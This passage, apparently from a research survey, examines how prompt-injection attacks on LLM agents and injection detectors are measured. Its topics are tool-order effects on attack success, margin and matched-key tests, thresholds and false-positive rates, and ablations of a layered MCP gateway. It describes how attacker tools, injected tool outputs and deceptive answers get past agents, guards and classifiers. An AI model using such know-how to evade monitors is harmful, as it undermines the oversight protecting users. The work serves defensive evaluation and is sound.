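Sorting the tools by name is an obvious fix because it gives the same order every time, but it affects the ASR more than changing the seed does. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 118 of the 400 attacks succeeded with the tools in reverse order and 193 with them in sorted order, a rise of 18.8 percentage points. The verdict differed between the two orders for 93 attacks, 84 of which succeeded only in the sorted order.

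These changes do not cancel out, because ASB names attacker tools and harmless tools differently. All the attacker tools have names with initial capitals, like DiagnosisManipulation, while the harmless tools have lower-case names with words joined by underscores. Computers normally sort capitals before lower-case letters, so sorting always puts the attacker tool first and reverse sorting always puts it last. A new seed, by contrast, moves it forward in some cases and back in others.

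Agents that favour the first tool in a list call the attacker tool more often when it comes first. This preference can exist in a model with no defence, unlike the position bias that fine-tuning against injection produced in Mistral. Sorting also raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 6.5 points each, but the other four agents' ASR changed by at most 2.5 points. Tool order therefore affected comparisons between agents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart in reverse order, but Llama-3.1-8B looked 12.6 points more vulnerable in sorted order.

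Language models used as guards have a similar weakness. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven models whether each of 98 proposed tool calls should be allowed, blocked or referred to a person. They also rearranged the evidence without changing its content. Six models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the calls, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 7%.

### The margin test

All three of ASB's prompt defences add text. *Instructional prevention* wraps a warning around the user's task. *Delimiters* put markers around the task, and the system prompt mentions these markers. The *sandwich* defence repeats the task after every tool result.

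On Llama-3.1-8B, the sandwich defence lowered the ASR by 4.5 points under one seed and by 1.8 under another. Neither figure is convincing alone, because the undefended agent's ASR can move by 5 points between seeds. Bounite and Iklassov's margin test calculates the smallest effect that changes of this kind could not reverse.

The calculation starts with one agent and *n* cases. If changing the seed alters *k* verdicts, the *influence* of that change is I = k ÷ n. Each altered verdict moves the ASR by 1 ÷ n, so the ASR can move by at most I, which happens only if every change goes in the same direction. A defence's effect, Δ, is the difference between the defended and undefended ASRs. Both can move, so the largest possible change in Δ is the sum of the two influences:

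|Δ(seed 1) − Δ(seed 2)| ≤ I(undefended) + I(defended)

This sum is the *margin*. If an effect is larger than the margin, changing that many verdicts in each arm cannot reverse its sign, even if every change goes against the defence. The researchers attribute an effect to a defence only if it exceeds the margin under both seeds.

In an invented test with 20 attacks, 10 succeed without the defence under each seed, but one attack succeeds only under the first seed and another only under the second. Two verdicts therefore change, an influence of 10 points. With the defence, 6 attacks succeed under the first seed and 5 under the second, and only one verdict changes, an influence of 5 points. The defence lowers the ASR by 20 points under the first seed and 25 under the second. Both reductions exceed the 15-point margin, so the effect passes. In the worst case, the undefended count would fall from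 10 to 8 and the defended count would rise from 6 to 7, so fewer attacks would still succeed with the defence.

Now suppose that 8 attacks succeed with the defence under the first seed and 7 under the second. The effects are 10 and 15 points, both within the margin. The same worst case would give 8 successes without the defence and 9 with it, so the defence would appear to do harm.

For the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B, changing the seed altered 59 undefended and 44 defended verdicts. The margin is (59 + 44) ÷ 400 = 25.8 points, many times larger than either measured effect.

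### Eighteen pairs of agent and defence

The researchers applied the test to each defence on six of the seven agents. Each cell below gives the change in ASR, in points, under two seeds, with the margin in brackets.

| Agent | Instructional prevention | Delimiters | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 (6.2), passes | +5.3, +5.6 (9.7) | −0.3, −0.3 (9.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0, −21.2 (20.2), passes | −14.8, −11.8 (24.5) | −4.5, −1.8 (25.8) |
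| Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0, −8.5 (5.0), passes | −8.2, −8.5 (5.2), passes | +0.8, −0.5 (6.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.2, −3.2 (5.0) | +18.0, +20.5 (8.0), passes | −3.0, −2.2 (3.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.0, +2.5 (19.5) | −15.2, −14.0 (18.8) | −18.5, −16.0 (21.0) |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2.2, +3.2 (11.5) | +1.5, +2.6 (11.0) | +0.2, +0.2 (9.0) |

Five effects pass. Instructional prevention lowers the ASR of three agents, while delimiters lower it for Qwen3.5-9B and raise it for Qwen3-8B. An average over agents would hide that delimiters made Qwen3-8B considerably easier to attack.

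A defence can fail the test and still have an effect. The sandwich defence lowered Qwen3-32B's ASR by 16 points or more under both seeds, while the undefended ASR varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. It fails because the test assumes that the changes might all go against the defence. If each case could only take one of its two measured verdicts, half the margin would be enough, and this effect and five others would pass. The full margin allows for an unmeasured state that pushes most cases the same way, as sorting did.

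The test can also be too lenient, because it uses only two seeds. Across three to six seeds, 1.5 to 2.3 times as many verdicts changed at least once as changed between two seeds. The pass for instructional prevention on Llama-3.1-8B is particularly fragile. It would fail if the margin used the largest influence found between any two undefended seeds, which is 22.5 points. Sorting the tools instead of reverse sorting them changed 23.3% of the undefended agent's verdicts, which alone would make the margin larger than either measured effect.

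The original ASB paper reported 39 effects of these three defences on thirteen models, each as a single value. Bounite and Iklassov calculate that 32 of them are 5 points or less, no larger than the change in ASR from a new seed on Llama-3.1-8B. The models were different, so this does not show that those effects were spurious, but a reader cannot tell from single values whether they were.

### Averaging over matched orders

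To test for small effects, Bounite and Iklassov replaced ASB's set order with a *keyed order*, in which a random key gives each case its own reproducible shuffle of the tools. With the key fixed, changing Python's seed no longer altered any verdict for any of the seven agents. Changing the key still altered some verdicts, but the researchers could now draw many keys and average the results.

They could also estimate how much noise the averaging would remove. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* under a random key, its outcome has variance p(1 − p), and two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). The disagreement between runs therefore gives the noise directly. If I is the average share of cases on which two runs disagree, and the cases vary independently, the average ASR over *K* keys has standard deviation

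SD = √(I ÷ 2nK)

Two keys gave different results on 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's 400 cases. That implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for one run and 0.5 points for the average of eight runs.

The first comparison used *disjoint keys*, with six keys for the defended agent and six others for the undefended one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the sandwich defence lowered the ASR by 3.2 points. However, the undefended agent's own ASR was 1.6 points higher under the defended arm's keys than under the keys it had been given. This difference had hidden a third of the effect:

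−3.2 = −4.8 + 1.6

*Matched keys* remove this confound by using the same keys in both arms, so each case has the same tool order with and without the defence. With eight matched keys, the sandwich defence lowered the ASR by 4.6 points on average. Because the researchers had designed that comparison after seeing earlier results, they ran another with eight new keys and an analysis fixed in advance. The ASR fell under every key, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and by 4.8 on average.

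If the defence made no difference, each of the eight results would be equally likely to be a rise or a fall of the same size. There are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs, and only two (all falls or all rises) give an average this far from zero. The p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 256, or about 0.008, which becomes 0.016 after correcting for testing two agents. On the other agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the average change was +0.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

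The margin test could not attribute the 4.8-point effect to the defence because it allows for an order chosen to make the defence look bad. Even with six keys in each arm, the margin for this comparison was 15.6 points. The matched test measures only whether the defence lowers the ASR on average across random orders, so opposite changes can cancel. It is the better test when the researchers draw the orders themselves, while the margin test suits results whose order somebody may have selected. Averaging also takes more computation. A comparison with eight keys in each arm took 8 to 38 hours of GPU time, depending on the agent.

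Both tests need a stable server. On InjecAgent, two server instances with identical settings disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts under the same seed. When the researchers used models through commercial services, an identical rerun changed 13.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts on ASB and 8.1% of Gemini 4 Argon's, so they could not isolate the seed's effect. Their defence results come from one benchmark and from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. They drew their keys at random but did not publish a commitment to them beforehand. Their method also cannot remove an ordering they do not know about.

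### Agents that stopped calling tools

Even when tool order does not explain a lower ASR, the agent may have stopped using its tools rather than become better at resisting attacks. ASB counts an attack as failed when the agent makes no tool call. For the four decreases that passed the margin test, between 35% and 69% of the attacks that the defence stopped ended without a tool call.

Instructional prevention on Mistral-Nemo-12B had the highest share. Of the 110 attacks that succeeded only without the defence, 76 ended with no tool call because the defended agent wrote plans instead of acting on them. This is close to indiscriminate refusal, although the agent's output never contains an explicit refusal.

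In ASB's prompt-injection test, the ASR is the product of two quantities:

ASR = share of cases with a tool call × ASR among those cases

| Agent and defence | Cases with a tool call | ASR among those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | 94.6% → 40.8% | 32.8% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 80.8% → 44.2% | 24.5% → 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 50.2% → 82.5% | 19.4% → 33.6% |

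Delimiters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's ASR entirely by making the agent act less often. When it acted, it was no better at avoiding the attacker tool. With delimiters, Qwen3-8B acted more often and also chose the attacker tool more often when it acted. Mistral-Nemo-12B's ASR fell by 26 points, but it would have fallen by about 18 if only the agent's rate of acting had changed. The remaining 8 points could mean that the warning helped the agent choose its tools better. However, the defended agent acted in fewer cases, and the attacks in those cases may have been easier to resist.

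Inaction also harms the user's task. Under instructional prevention, Llama-3.1-8B's task success fell from 50.5% to 17.0% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 33.5% to 18.0%. Mistral-Nemo-12B's stayed at 2.3%, which shows little about how much the defence reduces task success because the undefended agent was already failing nearly every task. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring task completion during attacks as well as in harmless runs, to distinguish defences that block the attack and let the agent finish its task from those that stop the agent from acting.

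### Runs that never reached the model

ASB also counts an attack as failed when a software error keeps it from reaching the model. Its client program sends two system messages at the start of each conversation, and the prompt templates of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B reject the second. Bounite and Iklassov launched four runs of the delimiters defence without correcting this. The server rejected all 400 requests in each run, and ASB reported an ASR of 0%, as if delimiters had stopped every attack.

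*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) had already reported implementation bugs and flawed success metrics in a group of agent benchmarks that included ASB. Bounite and Iklassov's remedy is a third verdict, *inconclusive*, for runs that failed before producing a measurement. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) uses the same label when an agent never encounters the injected text and gives no security warning, since such a run does not show how the agent would have responded.

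Partial failures are harder to notice. With delimiters, Mistral-Nemo-12B's template rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 without them. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs, the ASR rose from 30.3% without delimiters to 35.6% with them. The ASR reported by ASB does not show this increase, as it was 30.5% without delimiters and 30.0% with them.

Excluding the rejected cases does not fully solve the problem, because they may differ from the rest. In one run, 120 attacks succeeded among the 329 cases that produced a result. The ASR over all 400 cases would be 30.0% if the 71 missing attacks had all failed and 47.8% if they had all succeeded. The undefended ASR of 30.5% is near the bottom of that range, so delimiters probably made this agent more vulnerable, but a very small benefit is still possible.

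## Prompt-injection detectors compared at different thresholds

Each of the three prompt defences on Agent Security Bench is either in the prompt or not, but a detector also has a threshold, which a developer can move without changing the rest of the detector. A comparison of two detectors, or of one detector with and without some component, can therefore end up measuring the difference between two thresholds.

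### From scores to decisions

Most prompt-injection detectors are classifiers that give each input a score between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 1 a detector flags nothing, and at 0 it flags almost everything. Each threshold gives a false positive rate (FPR) and a true positive rate (TPR). The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots these pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a good detector's curve rises steeply near the left edge. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

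Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve. The curve itself moves only if the detector ranks the inputs differently.

The simplest way to set a threshold is to keep the default of 0.5, which treats a false alarm as no worse than a missed attack. Many developers instead pick the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data, meaning labelled examples kept apart from both training and testing. F1 combines the TPR with *precision*, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks:

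F1 = 2 × precision × TPR ÷ (precision + TPR)

Developers who worry most about false alarms fix the false positive rate. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on benign inputs, which gives a false positive rate of 1%, and keeps that threshold for every later test.

Researchers can also choose a threshold after seeing the test results, which Arp and colleagues warned about. To avoid this, *From Detection to Decision* (2026) fits its thresholds on a separate set of 2,000 examples and freezes them before the final test. These include the thresholds that send uncertain inputs to a second model. The paper uses any point later read off the final test's curve only to describe the results.

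A detector's threshold means little without the error rates it produces, so two papers' results are not comparable just because both use 0.5. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed. The detector was based on DeBERTa-v3, a small Microsoft language model that many detectors build on. The thresholds with the best validation F1 were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, but F1 on the test set was about 0.988 each time.

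### An invented example

Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for benign inputs and *m* for attacks. If *t* is the threshold and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

TPR = 1 − Φ(t − m)

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for benign prompts and 2 for injections. If it flags every prompt that scores above 2.00, it catches 50% of injections and wrongly flags 2.3% of benign prompts. Lowering the threshold to 1.28 raises those rates to 76% and 10%. A developer who added a useless component and lowered the threshold at the same time could therefore report that the component raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points.

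A better detector with *m* = 2.5 needs a threshold of 2.33 to keep its FPR at 1%. Its TPR is then 57%, so it looks 19 points worse than the weaker detector did at an FPR of 10%.

| Invented detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (attack mean 2) | 37% | 76% | 0.92 |
| Better (attack mean 2.5) | 57% | 89% | 0.96 |

The misleading difference splits in the same way as the template example at the start:

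57 − 76 = (57 − 37) + (37 − 76) = 20 − 39

The better detector gains 20 points at the same FPR, and the stricter threshold loses 39. The gain is 20 points when the developer matches the two detectors at an FPR of 1% but 13 points at 10%, so a matched comparison has to include the FPR.

### Real detectors held to a fixed rate

In an early demonstration, *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptGuard, Meta's detector at the time, on about 24,000 inputs. At the default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. At 0.999, it caught 17.0% with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Lowering the false-positive rate to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which PromptGuard caught 12.8% of attacks, 10 percentage points fewer than at the default.

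Meta had reported a TPR of 71% at the same 1% FPR on its own data. Thresholds cannot explain that gap. The test inputs differed, and Jacob and colleagues counted only PromptGuard's injection label, not its separate jailbreak label. Meta has since released Prompt Guard 2, so these figures are out of date, but they show that reported TPRs can differ widely even at the same FPR.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) re-evaluated fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents read. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, includes the correct tool calls for every task. Liu replayed those calls without a language model, which gave tool outputs that were harmless by construction. He then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the calls and labelled every changed output as injected. He also prompted two general-purpose models to act as detectors.

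| On AgentDojo | TPR at threshold 0.5 | FPR at threshold 0.5 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 58.6% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 73.1% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 77.5% | 6.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 87.0% | 11.8% | 55.3% |

PIGuard is 4 points behind the prompted Qwen model at the default threshold of 0.5, but 55 points behind at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gap widens because nearly all of PIGuard's detections at 0.5 depended on also flagging a fifth of the harmless outputs.

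Results at the default threshold of 0.5 also understate how badly PIGuard transfers between benchmarks. At that threshold, PIGuard caught 92.6% of attacks on BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code, and 73.1% on AgentDojo, while its FPR rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. With the FPR held to 1% on each benchmark, its TPR fell from 95.1% on BIPIA to 2.1% on AgentDojo.

PIGuard failed at a low FPR, but several newer detectors did far better, which shows that the task is possible. Horizon-Labs, released in 2026 and trained on text resembling tool outputs, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks at 1% FPR, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69.4%.

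### Ablations that change with the threshold

Liu also changed the input to some detectors, in effect running a set of small ablations. In the results below, Sheltron's false positive rates at the default threshold come from AgentDojo's clean outputs, and the other figures come from the set with planted attacks.

| Change | Result without a fixed FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard: remove field names from tool outputs | FPR at 0.5 falls from 20.0% to 6.7% | 2.1% → 3.0% |
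| Sheltron: tag the input as a tool result | FPR at 0.5 falls from 28.6% to 10.6% | 30.3% → 20.1% |
| Sheltron: add the user's request | AUC rises from 0.86 to 0.91 | 20.1% → 9.0% |

Removing the field names improves PIGuard's results at the default threshold, where its TPR rose slightly, from 73.1% to 74.3%, and its false alarms fell by two thirds. But a developer who needs an FPR of 1% gains almost nothing from the change. For Sheltron, a 2026 detector that accepts information about a text's source, each change appears to help by one measure and hurt by the other. Sheltron's documentation does not describe adding the user's request, and Liu suggests that such inputs may simply differ from those the model was trained on.

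Shire and Kim ran a control that more directly separates the effect of a component from that of its threshold. They retrained detectors with 419 added harmless prompts containing security language, to teach them not to flag such text. On the full set of difficult harmless prompts, the DeBERTa detector's FPR fell from 38.3% to 18.4%. Retraining also changed the threshold that validation data would select, so they ran each original detector at the threshold of its retrained counterpart. The original detectors' FPRs stayed near their old levels, which means that the drop after retraining came from the new training data and not the new threshold.

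A small gain is hard to interpret without such a control. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested hand-written rules that look for signs of injection, such as text posing as a system message. On the paper's largest test set, adding one version of the rules to a detector based on sentence meaning raised macro-F1 (the average of F1 for attacks and F1 for benign inputs) from 0.715 to 0.730, the best result on that set. But the AUC and the TPRs at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR were identical to four decimal places with and without the rules.

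The rules therefore did not change the ranking that those measures capture. Akinrele and Gowda chose a separate threshold for each version, so the difference in threshold alone could have produced the whole gain in macro-F1. The rules might also have changed individual decisions without changing the recorded scores. Running both versions at the same FPR and publishing the decisions would show which explanation is correct.

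### When the AUC favours a different detector

Comparing AUCs avoids having to choose a threshold, but the AUC averages over the whole curve, including FPRs that no developer would accept. In the invented example, the better detector catches more attacks at every FPR, so any measure ranks the two correctly. Real detectors' curves can cross, and the ranking then depends on the FPR. Suppose a third detector's attack scores have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Its AUC is 0.87, lower than the weaker detector's 0.92. At an FPR of 1%, it catches 53% of attacks and the weaker detector catches 37%, but at an FPR of 10%, it catches 73% and the weaker detector catches 76%. This happens because its attack scores are more spread out, with many far above the benign scores and many others well within the benign range.

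Akinrele and Gowda found this pattern in tests on 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts written to contain words common in attacks. TF-IDF is a simple method based on word frequencies, while DeBERTa and RoBERTa are fine-tuned language models. The figures are averages over three training splits.

| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.92 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
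| DeBERTa | 0.88 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 11.1% | 34.8% | 56.9% |
| RoBERTa with structural rules | 0.76 | 27.9% | 44.5% | 53.2% |

TF-IDF has the highest AUC and macro-F1, but DeBERTa catches more attacks at 1% and 5% FPR. In the ablation in the last two rows, the rules lower AUC but more than double the TPR at 1% FPR.

DeBERTa's TPR at 1% FPR had a standard deviation of 19.2 points across the three splits, and TF-IDF's had a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so DeBERTa's 12-point lead in average TPR could easily be chance. The results better support the finding that the measures can disagree than any claim about which detector is better.

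Comparing detectors at one low false-positive rate can mislead in the same way as comparing their AUCs. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765).

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.5% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

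The reported conclusion that InjecGuard is better at low false positive rates (FPRs) holds at three of the four FPRs compared, but not at 0.1%. A paper that reported results at only one FPR could truthfully present either detector as better, depending on the FPR chosen. Publishing the full curve, or at least results at several FPRs fixed in advance, prevents this selective reporting.

### Which benign inputs set the threshold

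An FPR of 1% is always measured on a particular set of harmless inputs. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calibrates detectors separately on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and on prompts from real users. In the real-user setting, it then measures the FPR on other real-user prompts, because a threshold chosen to give 1% may not give 1% on new inputs.

At a threshold of 0.5, the DeBERTa detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign inputs, but 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts that they had drawn from public collections because the prompts mentioned security, instructions or system prompts. Wrong labels cannot explain a rate this high, because two people checked whether a sample of 200 from the wider set of difficult prompts was harmless and disagreed about only one of them. The detector could easily flag a request for help with a system prompt that resists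 attacks.

Shire and Kim found no threshold that gave any of their three detectors, in any training run, both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and an FPR of at most 10% on the 872 prompts. For DeBERTa, the lowest FPR that still met the F1 target averaged 22.6%. In the run whose scores they examined, about a third of the difficult prompts scored above 0.9, which is in the range of the attacks rather than near the boundary. The result depends partly on the F1 target, because a smaller detector, DistilBERT, could meet even a 5% limit on the wider set if its TPR was allowed to fall to 78.9%. The 872 prompts are a stress test, so the FPR on them doesn't estimate the FPR on normal traffic.

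The choice of benign inputs also affects whether a component seems to work. The 419 extra training prompts lowered DeBERTa's FPR from 48.1% to 0.1% on difficult prompts the researchers had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 prompts from public collections. Depending on which set an ablation used, the extra training data would appear either to remove almost all false positives or to have almost no effect.

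In another ablation, Jacob and colleagues removed chatbot conversations from their detector's training data. They set the thresholds of both versions on text from applications, because the reduced version had not been trained on conversations. At the strictest setting, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.05%, the reduced version caught 70.9% of attacks and the full version caught 53.7%, although the two were close at higher FPRs. The full version raised far fewer false alarms on conversations. A company that screens only application traffic could reasonably prefer the reduced version, while one that also runs a chatbot could reasonably prefer the full version.

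Attacks also differ between test sets, and matching the FPR doesn't correct for this. Liu compared how the fifteen detectors ranked on different benchmarks at 1% FPR, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. It was 0.28 even between AgentDojo and τ-bench, a second agent benchmark with simulated shop and airline records. A detector called Prismor caught 72.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%.

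Training data probably accounts for PIGuard's success on BIPIA. Its published training set contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None contains the attacks Liu used for testing, but they have the same format and source as the test inputs. Familiar attack wording alone did not help. Inside τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of injections whose text had been in its training data as short prompts and 55.8% of those whose text had not. A detector trained on inputs of the same form as the test has an advantage over other detectors at every threshold.

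### Too few harmless inputs

The few benign inputs with the highest scores determine the threshold for a low FPR, so a small benign set gives an unstable threshold. With 200 benign inputs, an FPR of 1% means two false alarms. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 benign inputs could still have a true FPR of about 1%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign inputs with no false alarms.

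Akinrele and Gowda chose their macro-F1 thresholds on validation sets with 41 benign prompts, and their ordinary test sets had 40. One false alarm in 40 is a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.5%, so a true positive rate (TPR) reported at 1% FPR on such a set is either the TPR with no false alarms or an interpolation between the TPRs at zero and one false alarm.

The 585 benign outputs in Liu's AgentDojo set are almost certainly 195 outputs counted three times each. AgentDojo gave 339 clean outputs. Liu replayed the same calls under three attack templates and labelled an output benign if it was identical to the clean version. This produced 585 benign and 432 injected outputs, which are three times 195 and three times 144, and 195 and 144 add up to 339. With this triple counting, a strict 1% limit allows a false alarm on only one of the 195 outputs, because two would make 6 out of 585, or 1.03%.

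This helps to explain why the 95% interval for the prompted Llama model's TPR runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu attributes the width to a few benign outputs with high scores. The true uncertainty may be greater, since his resampling appears to treat the copies as independent. PIGuard's interval is much narrower, from 0% to 4.4%, but the changes in Sheltron's TPR at 1% FPR could depend on one or two benign outputs.

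Liu also picked each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs he used for the evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors. Jacob and colleagues did the same and wrote that they should have used validation data. Every detector in each study had the same advantage, so the comparisons remain roughly fair. However, the TPRs predict performance in deployment less reliably, because a developer has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives.

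### Precision when attacks are rare

The TPR and FPR do not depend on how common attacks are, but precision does. If *a* is the share of inputs that are attacks,

precision = a × TPR ÷ [a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR]

Shire and Kim calculated the precision of their two fine-tuned detectors at several values of *a*, with the thresholds that validation data had selected.

| Attacks among all inputs | DeBERTa precision | DistilBERT precision |
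|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

The DeBERTa detector has an F1 of 0.988 on the test set, where about half the inputs are attacks. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, 93 of every 100 inputs flagged would be harmless. F1 includes precision, which depends on the share of attacks, so the threshold with the best F1 on this test set suits a product in which about half the inputs are attacks. F1 and precision are not directly comparable between papers whose test sets contain different shares of attacks, even for the same detector.

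If the two invented detectors each screened a million inputs containing 1,000 attacks, the weaker one at 10% FPR would catch about 760 attacks and block about 100,000 harmless inputs. The better one at 1% FPR would catch about 570 attacks and block about 10,000 harmless inputs. With its higher TPR, the weaker detector would catch about 190 more attacks, but it would also block about 90,000 more harmless inputs.

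The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per tool output or per task. An agent may read several outputs during a task, and a false alarm on any of them can stop the task. In Liu's tests at the default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of clean AgentDojo outputs, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

### Fixing the attacks caught instead

Researchers can also reverse the comparison by requiring a detector to stop every successful attack and measuring how many harmless requests it then refuses. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this measure for classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a bomb. People judged which jailbreaks had produced dangerous answers. The researchers then set the threshold at the lowest score the classifier gave any of those answers, and counted how many ordinary requests from AlpacaEval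 scored high enough to be refused. They considered a defence broken if it refused more than 5% of these requests.

The measure reveals serious gaps that a low average could hide. A classifier based on GPT-4o had to refuse 0.24% of ordinary requests to stop one family of attacks, but 100% to stop another, in which the answer contained text meant to deceive the classifier.

This score can also penalise a single miss heavily. The researchers' own classifier missed one of 321 existing jailbreaks, an attack success rate of 0.3%. The classifier gives only a yes or no, with no threshold to lower, so the only way to stop the remaining attack was to refuse everything, which gave it a score of 100%. It scored 0.12% against the other four kinds of attack.

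The lowest-scoring attack alone decides the result, so the compared runs have to use the same number of attacks. For the weaker invented detector, the lowest of 10 attack scores is typically about 0.5, and stopping all 10 means refusing about 32% of benign inputs. The lowest of 100 is typically about −0.5, which raises the refusal rate to 69%. The measure is reasonable when one successful attack would be a disaster, but it is a poor way to compare papers that tried different numbers of attacks.

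## Switching off one stage of a layered gateway

Many layered defences have two thresholds and send inputs that score between them to a slower classifier. If a researcher switches that classifier off, something else has to decide what happens to those inputs. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied this problem in BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group. BARBICAN checks requests between a language model and its tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting the two. Removing one of its stages changed 12, 135 or 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on how they defined "off".

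### How BARBICAN reaches a decision

BARBICAN's documentation describes four tiers. The first applies fixed rules to detect known attack patterns, the second is a semantic stage that compares the input's meaning with stored examples, and the third sets the thresholds. The fourth is the *arbitrator*, a small DeBERTa model that classifies borderline inputs. When the researchers recorded the output of every stage, they found active components that the documentation omits. One combines seven signals into a single score, and another blocks inputs that closely match any of 118 stored texts.

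With *s* for the score, *t_r* for the review threshold and *t_b* for the block threshold, the intended rule is:

s ≥ t_b: block

t_r ≤ s < t_b: review

s < t_r: allow

In the tests, *t_b* was 0.49 and *t_r* was 0.36, or 0.33 for inputs with a risk signal. Five hand-written "rescue" rules also send inputs to review. The inputs that reach the arbitrator make up the *review band*.

If the arbitrator's verdict is "malicious", the input is always blocked. A "benign" verdict rarely prevents a block, because the input normally stays in review and, since no person reviews anything in these tests, a fail-closed rule blocks whatever is still unresolved. The two exceptions are a release rule, which lets an input through if the remaining evidence against it is weak, and a separate gate, which accepts a benign verdict if eight further conditions hold.

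### Four ways to test a stage

| Operation | What the researcher does to the stage | What happens to routing and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches it off | Depends on how the switch works |
| Constant substitution | Runs it, but overwrites every verdict with the same value | Unchanged |
| Repair | Corrects a fault in it | Unchanged |
| Transplant | Puts a different, separately tested classifier in its place | Unchanged |

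Only replacing the stage's verdicts with a constant isolates their effect, because deleting the stage also removes the rules around it. Testing both "malicious" and "benign" as the constant shows how far the verdicts could move the gateway's decisions in each direction.

Repairing a stage or transplanting a replacement shows whether a better classifier would make a better gateway. Repair is possible only if the stage has a fixable fault, as BARBICAN's arbitrator did, although nobody knew it at the time of the original evaluation. A transplant requires only a suitable replacement.

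### Three meanings of "off"

A developer who deletes the arbitrator can allow every prompt in the band, leave those prompts in review without a verdict, or let the gateway's fallback decide. Each is a reasonable way to represent a missing arbitrator. In the tests, 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts fell in the band.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Off, band let through | 674 |
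| Off, band left unresolved | 135 |
| Off, fallback used | 12 |
| Every verdict "benign" | 140 |
| Every verdict "malicious" | 12 |

BARBICAN's own switch lets the band through, which changes the status of its inputs from "review" to "allowed", so a different rule applies to them. A later step blocks 6,767 of the allowed inputs again because of earlier risk signals, and the gateway releases the other 686. If the same inputs stay in review with a benign verdict, the gateway releases only 152, because the release rule for reviews is stricter. Using the switch changed 674 decisions, 673 of which were attacks that the gateway now missed. A conventional ablation table would have credited the arbitrator with all 673 detections, even though most of that loss was unrelated to its verdicts.

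Leaving the band unresolved gives nearly the same count as fixing every verdict at "benign", because the inputs stay in review either way. Using the fallback gives the same count as fixing every verdict at "malicious".

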